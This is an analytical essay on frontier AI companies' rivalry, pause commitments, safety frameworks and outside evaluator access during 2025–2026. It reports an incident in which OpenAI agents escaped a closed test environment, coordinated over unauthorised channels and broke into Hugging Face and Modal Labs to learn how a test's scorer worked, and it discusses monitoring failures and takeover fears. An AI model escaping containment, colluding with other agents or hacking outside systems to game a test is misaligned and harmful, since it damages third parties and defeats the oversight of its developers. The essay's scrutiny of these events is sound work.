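If Murati is right, Altman gave a false reason for skipping a safety check, but her testimony does not establish why. He may have wanted to save time, misunderstood the lawyers or thought the review unnecessary. Murati does not mention a competitor in the reported testimony. She also did not present the episode mainly as a safety dispute, and called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". The case is better evidence about how a safety check can fail than about rivalry. This check held because a senior colleague asked the person Altman had cited instead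 of relying on his word.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, so damage to Altman's reputation could help her. But she testified under penalty of perjury, and she did not always side with Altman's opponents. She criticised the board for dismissing him in 2023, saying that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Other witnesses supported her general complaint. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he explained as an attempt to save the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former director, said the board had been concerned about Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Such resistance matters when a board wants a pause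 or an audit, whatever the cause, but neither witness's reported testimony links it to a wish to beat anyone.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman rejected these descriptions on 12 May. He said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and denied misleading anyone at the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he had not tried to deceive the board.

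Altman also testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI. He thought Musk was jealous of OpenAI's success and had attacked it while building a competitor. OpenAI argued that Musk sued to weaken it and help xAI. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Each man said that he was motivated by concern for humanity and that the other wanted to win or have power, and each stood to gain if the jury believed him.

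Money is another possible motive. Altman testified that he had no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman held stakes in, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If those dealings raised the value of his stakes, he could profit from OpenAI's growth without owning OpenAI shares.

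On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal.

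### Amodei's leaked memo

The most revealing recent message is a memo in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, attacked OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon had failed, the US government said it would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal the same day. Within hours, Amodei sent the memo to more than 2,000 employees, and the news site The Information published it on 4 March.

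In part of the memo, Amodei judged the safety of OpenAI's contract, which allowed all lawful uses but included technical safeguards. He estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model cannot detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it analyses comes from Americans. Engineers can assess that argument regardless of their opinion of Altman.

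Other passages express distrust. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* quotes Amodei as writing that OpenAI had accepted the deal because it cared about "placating employees", whereas Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He also called some of Altman's statements "straight up lies". Near the end, he turned to winning over an audience. He wrote that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and worried that OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch", would believe Altman.

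Amodei had something to gain from the memo, since his staff had just seen their company lose government business. But internal memos are usually more candid than press releases, even though anyone who writes to 2,000 people should expect a leak. On 5 March he apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*). He also had a reason to apologise, because Anthropic was trying to calm its dispute with the government. He did not specifically withdraw the technical argument.

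Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger language against surveillance. This gives some support to the criticism of the contract but does not show that Altman lied. On the day Anthropic's CEO apologized, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, interprets this as a veiled reply. Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" over its advertising, and he and Anthropic's CEO had refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit.

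Amodei's conduct in the dispute is some evidence that a leader who dislikes a rival can still give up business to him. When Amodei turned down the contract, he may not have known that OpenAI would take it. But he knew on 5 March, after several agencies had begun switching to OpenAI, and he still kept both restrictions. The refusal also had benefits. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and accepting the Pentagon's terms could have alienated employees and customers.

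One unnamed person told Reuters that the breakdown was "an ego and diplomacy problem". This may suggest that Amodei was too proud to concede to the government, though not necessarily to Altman. The remark came amid complaints from investors who wanted a settlement, and it includes no evidence to show whether he acted from ego or principle.

### Interviews

In interviews, leaders and their former colleagues often attribute a rival's behaviour to personality. After Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI in 2025, Altman said that Musk's whole life was probably "from a position of insecurity". Altman was a competitor resisting a takeover, so his remark is not reliable evidence about Musk's psychology.

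Jon McNeill, a former Tesla president who was promoting a book about Musk's management methods, said that Altman looks at what Musk does and decides to do the opposite. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* reports a counterexample. When Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, OpenAI and xAI both made deals with the military. Winning a large customer seems to have mattered more to OpenAI than differing from Musk.

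This record covers some leaders much better than others. In the exhibits Field lists, Hassabis appears only in messages from people who feared or mistrusted him. Mark Zuckerberg hardly appears, except as a possible donor who Altman thought would refuse because he had his own AI laboratory. Neither man was a party to the lawsuit, so the lack of embarrassing messages from them is not evidence that they are less competitive.

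### Contact and cooperation

Some leaders describe friendlier relations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that he was in regular contact with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. He had recently texted Hassabis, with whom he co-founded DeepMind, to congratulate him on Google's Gemini 3 model (Ma, 2025, *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers*). Suleyman gains from appearing gracious, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. Still, someone who felt every rival's success as a personal loss would be unlikely to congratulate a rival on a successful product.

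Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested the safety of each other's models. This is stronger evidence than friendly words, because each company let a competitor look for its weaknesses. During the Pentagon dispute, Connie LaRossa, an OpenAI policy executive, said OpenAI was working to have Anthropic's risk designation removed, although OpenAI stood to gain customers from the designation. OpenAI may have feared that the government would use the same power against it. In September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

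AI companies can cooperate even if their leaders dislike each other. Each company can learn from the other's tests, and when both submit to testing, neither gives the other a one-sided advantage. Staff can run the tests without their chief executives meeting. A pause is harder to arrange this way because the chief executive usually has to approve it and a rival may benefit immediately.

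## What the companies did about pausing

A company loses time when it stops work, so a decision to stop is better evidence about its leaders than a text message or an insult. Between April 2025 and December 2026, frontier AI companies rewrote several promises to pause, and OpenAI stopped part of its training.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers AI that could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve itself. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security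 controls strict enough for that level.

The framework has an exception for competition. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

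Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI required a score of 80 when a rival released a similar model with a score of 30. The exception could let OpenAI drop as low as 31, because it would still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI would have to argue that the change added little risk, which is easier once criminals can already use the rival's model. However, two companies with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other, because neither may set its safeguards below the other's.

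The exception depends on a rival's precautions, not on which rival it is or whether OpenAI is behind. That fits the structural explanation better than the one based on competitive identity, although a leader eager to keep up with an old adversary could also use the exception.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstrips its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with a narrower one.

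The earlier policy had exceptions too, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out.

| Version | What Anthropic committed to | What it could do if a competitor was less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Lower its safeguards if the competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones |
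| February 2026 | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all competitors near that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match | Continue, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |

A model is "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. When Anthropic is ahead, its commitment to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

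Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",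 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund found the change worrying at first but came to prefer it to a promise to pause that they had already doubted Anthropic would keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. But they thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable would have much less effect if the company carried on. Others were harsher, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

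Anthropic argues like the leader in the simple race model who fears a careless rival. Such a leader should be willing to wait once rivals prove careful, and the new policy includes a commitment to do so. That commitment could oblige Anthropic to hold back a model while OpenAI moved ahead. A leader who could not bear losing to OpenAI would be unlikely to want to promise that. But the commitment applies only if every competitor near that level is careful, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. Anthropic can also change the policy quickly, and had issued three further versions by 26 May.

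### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's partial pause

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, which OpenAI then deactivated.

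On 7 August, OpenAI separately warned that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that Astra was not involved in the breach.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists what the company had stopped. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

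| Work that OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the breach, with work resuming case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date |
| Astra and cyber-related work that did not meet new security rules | Much of it still paused on 18 August |

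OpenAI did this alone, and no competitor had promised to wait. It said the cost and the delays to its research were great. This is the best evidence in the record that a frontier company can stop some work without an agreement. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another business, so it had to repair its test environment whatever its leader thought about racing. Legal risk and worried customers also gave it reasons to stop.

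The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week stop did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model in use takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed supply, about 20 of every 120 units of computing power would go to monitoring, cutting the monitored work by one sixth for as long as the rule lasts. Two weeks is about 4% of a year. However, the one-sixth cut applies only to work that OpenAI monitors, and the computing power needed for monitoring varies a great deal between tasks.

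It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its framework. It did not halt all development, because it let Astra work continue if it met the new security rules. It had to halt only if "cannot rule out" amounts to reaching the Critical level, in which case it should have specified safeguards for that level before continuing. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

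OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning. The framework calls for adequate safeguards but sets no minimum delay, so a quick release does not prove that OpenAI breached it. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

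### From the employees' letter to 12 September

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

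Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, which makes it less of an employee revolt than it might appear from the number of signatures. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, less than four months after it dropped its own commitment. The two positions are consistent, since in both cases Anthropic was willing to stop only if others did.

On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best.

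Four days later, Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times for Saturday 12 September in US Eastern time.

- At 10 a.m., Amodei's essay appeared.
- At about 11 a.m., Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.
- At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
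- At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to taking only the first of his three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would gain time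 "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Among the other endorsers, Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk and Hassabis praised the essay without promising any step by their own companies. Hassabis had handed over daily control of Google DeepMind a month earlier, so his message did not bind Pichai or Kavukcuoglu. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

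Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was more expensive than a message of support, because a listing could have raised a great deal of money. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since companies prefer to list when they look strongest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game".

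Berkowitz reports that late that night the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before the federal government acted. Otherwise, he wrote, he would see their statements as "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies they regulate. Altman partly accepted the point. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

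If a company accepted the dare to slow down alone, it would be hard to accuse its leader of seeking only favourable rules. But refusing would not show that the leader was cynical. A leader who sincerely feared AI might refuse just as readily, because slowing alone could let someone less careful take the lead.

### What changed by December

Outside evaluators began work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI announced similar agreements in November. There is much less sign that either company changed how fast it released models. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 on the market in July, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published tests of it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The last two releases were at most 75 days apart. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available in the summer, except for several weeks when US export controls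 forced the company to suspend it, and Fable 5.2 was out by 17 November.

These dates rule out a long break in releases but not a slowdown. A version number does not show how much a model improved, and a company can release a model it finished training months before. Altman also said that pacing meant progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Release dates cannot test that. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had planned before September, including the dates and sizes of its training runs.

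Anthropic's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel to his essay. He outlined legislation that would slow the most dangerous work, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale the same month.

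On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's IPO, researchers and public figures signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the commitment Anthropic dropped in February, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

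The accusation is right that there is a gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct, but OpenAI had also made its safeguards depend on competitors, ten months before the February change. One signatory, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, had explained in the spring why Anthropic attracted more criticism. He told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the companies "succumb to the incentives", but that Anthropic was the most striking because it had talked so much about safety.

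### Four explanations

The endorsements of 12 September are a poor test of competitive identity. A joint slowdown keeps the companies in the same order, so a leader can slow down without conceding to anyone. Altman and Musk could therefore agree with Amodei even if they would have hated to fall behind him.

Even so, competitive identity does not explain parts of the record well. Both men publicly credited a rival, and Altman adopted part of the rival's plan, months after accusing Anthropic of "doublespeak". A leader attached to winning should also resist a slowdown more when behind. Yet Musk was the first to agree, while he was renting computing power to his competitors and reportedly joking that his company could not compete. OpenAI held back its largest training run during a summer in which Anthropic was doing well. Zuckerberg's refusal would fit a wish to catch up before the companies'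 ranking is fixed, but his greater optimism about AI is enough to explain it. All of these decisions can be explained without competitive identity, though the endorsements required too little of the leaders to rule it out.

Structural pressure explains more of the record, including why OpenAI and Anthropic tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour and why releases continued after September. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from joint restraint but fears that the other will exploit its restraint. Shares in AI companies fell after the September announcements, so investors added to the pressure. The government did too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that the United States could not pause because China would not.

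Structural pressure explains the timing poorly, since the companies had been competing just as hard before the breach. It also does not explain why OpenAI stopped some training with no agreement in place, unless repairs and legal risk forced it to. Tegmark objects that the companies created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years. If so, the pressure is partly the result of their leaders' earlier choices.

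Sincere alarm explains the timing better. The breach gave people inside the companies a concrete reason to worry, and several said so in terms no marketing department would choose. But an alarmed company might have waited longer than 27 days to release a model for which it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Amodei's forecast of a possible takeover of the internet is also hard to reconcile with a promise to do nothing alone except admit evaluators. The race model offers one way to reconcile them, because even a leader who greatly fears disaster may continue if others would build the same thing anyway. This is a better excuse for refusing to stop entirely than for refusing shorter delays that would leave the company in the lead.

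The fourth reading, strategic positioning, is that the leaders backed a slowdown because it would help their companies. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown could head off harsher laws, burden smaller competitors with expensive standards and let the companies recover some of their spending. The leaders spoke 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI. Karpf adds that Amodei called for restraint while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Positioning does not explain why Musk, whose company was behind, would support rules that might keep it there. It also does not easily explain OpenAI's training pause, which came before the September campaign and delayed the company's own research.

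A combination of sincere alarm and structural pressure best fits the record. Leaders who feared the technology but also feared stopping alone would ask for a joint slowdown, accept evaluators and keep releasing models, as Amodei and Altman did. OpenAI's largest training run, which is on hold, could provide a sharper test. If OpenAI restarted it soon after a competitor's launch and had no new evidence of safety, the likelier reason would be pressure or rivalry. If OpenAI kept it on hold while Anthropic took a clear lead, Altman would be accepting a loss to a rival he has publicly quarrelled with, and he would have no joint agreement to limit it.

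## What the companies did about outside audits and weak safety evidence

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the only step he promised to take without waiting for competitors was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Within hours, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

A team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began work at Anthropic in October with access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's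 other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR's policy is to take no payment for its assessments. But Anthropic pays Accenture, and admitted when it announced the contract that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is so large that one client's fees probably matter little to the firm, though they may matter more to the people who run the contract.

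OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four groups that had signed agreements with the company by 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the details. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

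| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company may remove from reports | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
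| How the access ends | Anthropic can withdraw it | It runs for four months |

OpenAI also restricts what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo Research may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence, such as a gap in the logs, establishes it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

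In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI's agreements with them do not meet that promise. The agreements may meet the weaker pledge companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more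 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Altman made his promise so soon after Amodei's that OpenAI had little time to work out terms. He may have wanted to match a rival or to reassure the public after the Hugging Face breach. Either motive could have led him to make a promise that security staff and lawyers later narrowed.

Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's terms provide a real check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so a strict rule against social ties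 would exclude many competent evaluators.

Both companies also decide for themselves whether to release an AI model. In the formal model, even a leader who hates losing resists only audits that could delay a release, so accepting evaluators who cannot stop a release is weak evidence that a leader is willing to concede, though published criticism can still hurt the company.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

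Before either company's embedded programme began, METR had tried a smaller exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies could ask METR to leave information out, and METR states that nothing they removed was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

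The four companies differ widely in who leads and controls them, but all took part in outside testing. Meta took part, and Mark Zuckerberg later opposed a coordinated slowdown, so a leader can accept outside testing and still reject a pause.

SpaceXAI was not among the participants. Its absence is weak evidence that it refused, because METR may not have invited it, and Musk was folding the company into SpaceX around that time. When Musk praised Amodei's essay in September, he did not promise to admit evaluators.

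### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators changed considerably over the summer. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises. It could still remove non-public information, but it agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work.

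METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits totalling six days. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited the investigators back after they questioned how it had put together the data and then pointed out that the data were incomplete. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

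They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer for a cybersecurity test worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR says the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

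OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists questions outside the agreement, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May. They could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, and the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as "often-unreliable". Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty.

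METR acknowledges in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an evaluator that takes no fee has some of the same reasons to soften criticism as an accountant who fears losing a client, if it needs the company's permission to return.

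OpenAI's own report covered some of what METR could not examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says the report made clear that the company's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach. It conceded that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that those signals went back weeks. OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions that researchers had given the agents. The company had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the public had to rely on OpenAI and those advisers for an explanation of why nobody had stopped the agents, which was the question most embarrassing to managers.

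Outsiders would have had little chance of preventing the breach by testing finished products, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue for giving outside evaluators access during development. Late testing can also miss the version that the company releases. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

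### What Anthropic's evaluators could not publish

On 5 November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

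That reason is plausible, since details of how a company uses AI to build better AI would be useful to any competitor. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because readers cannot check conclusions without the evidence. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

The evaluators still disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate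 just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left out an uncertainty that the company had described privately. METR could not have found this omission without access to the private report. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism weeks before its share sale, when bad publicity could have been expensive. NPR notes that METR's findings led to calls for new regulation.

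### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

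The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

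Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform evaluators can tell them more than company rules allow, and a company can enforce a vague rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders could judge better if they knew what the three had shared, what the rules said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has reason to discourage both leaks and criticism.

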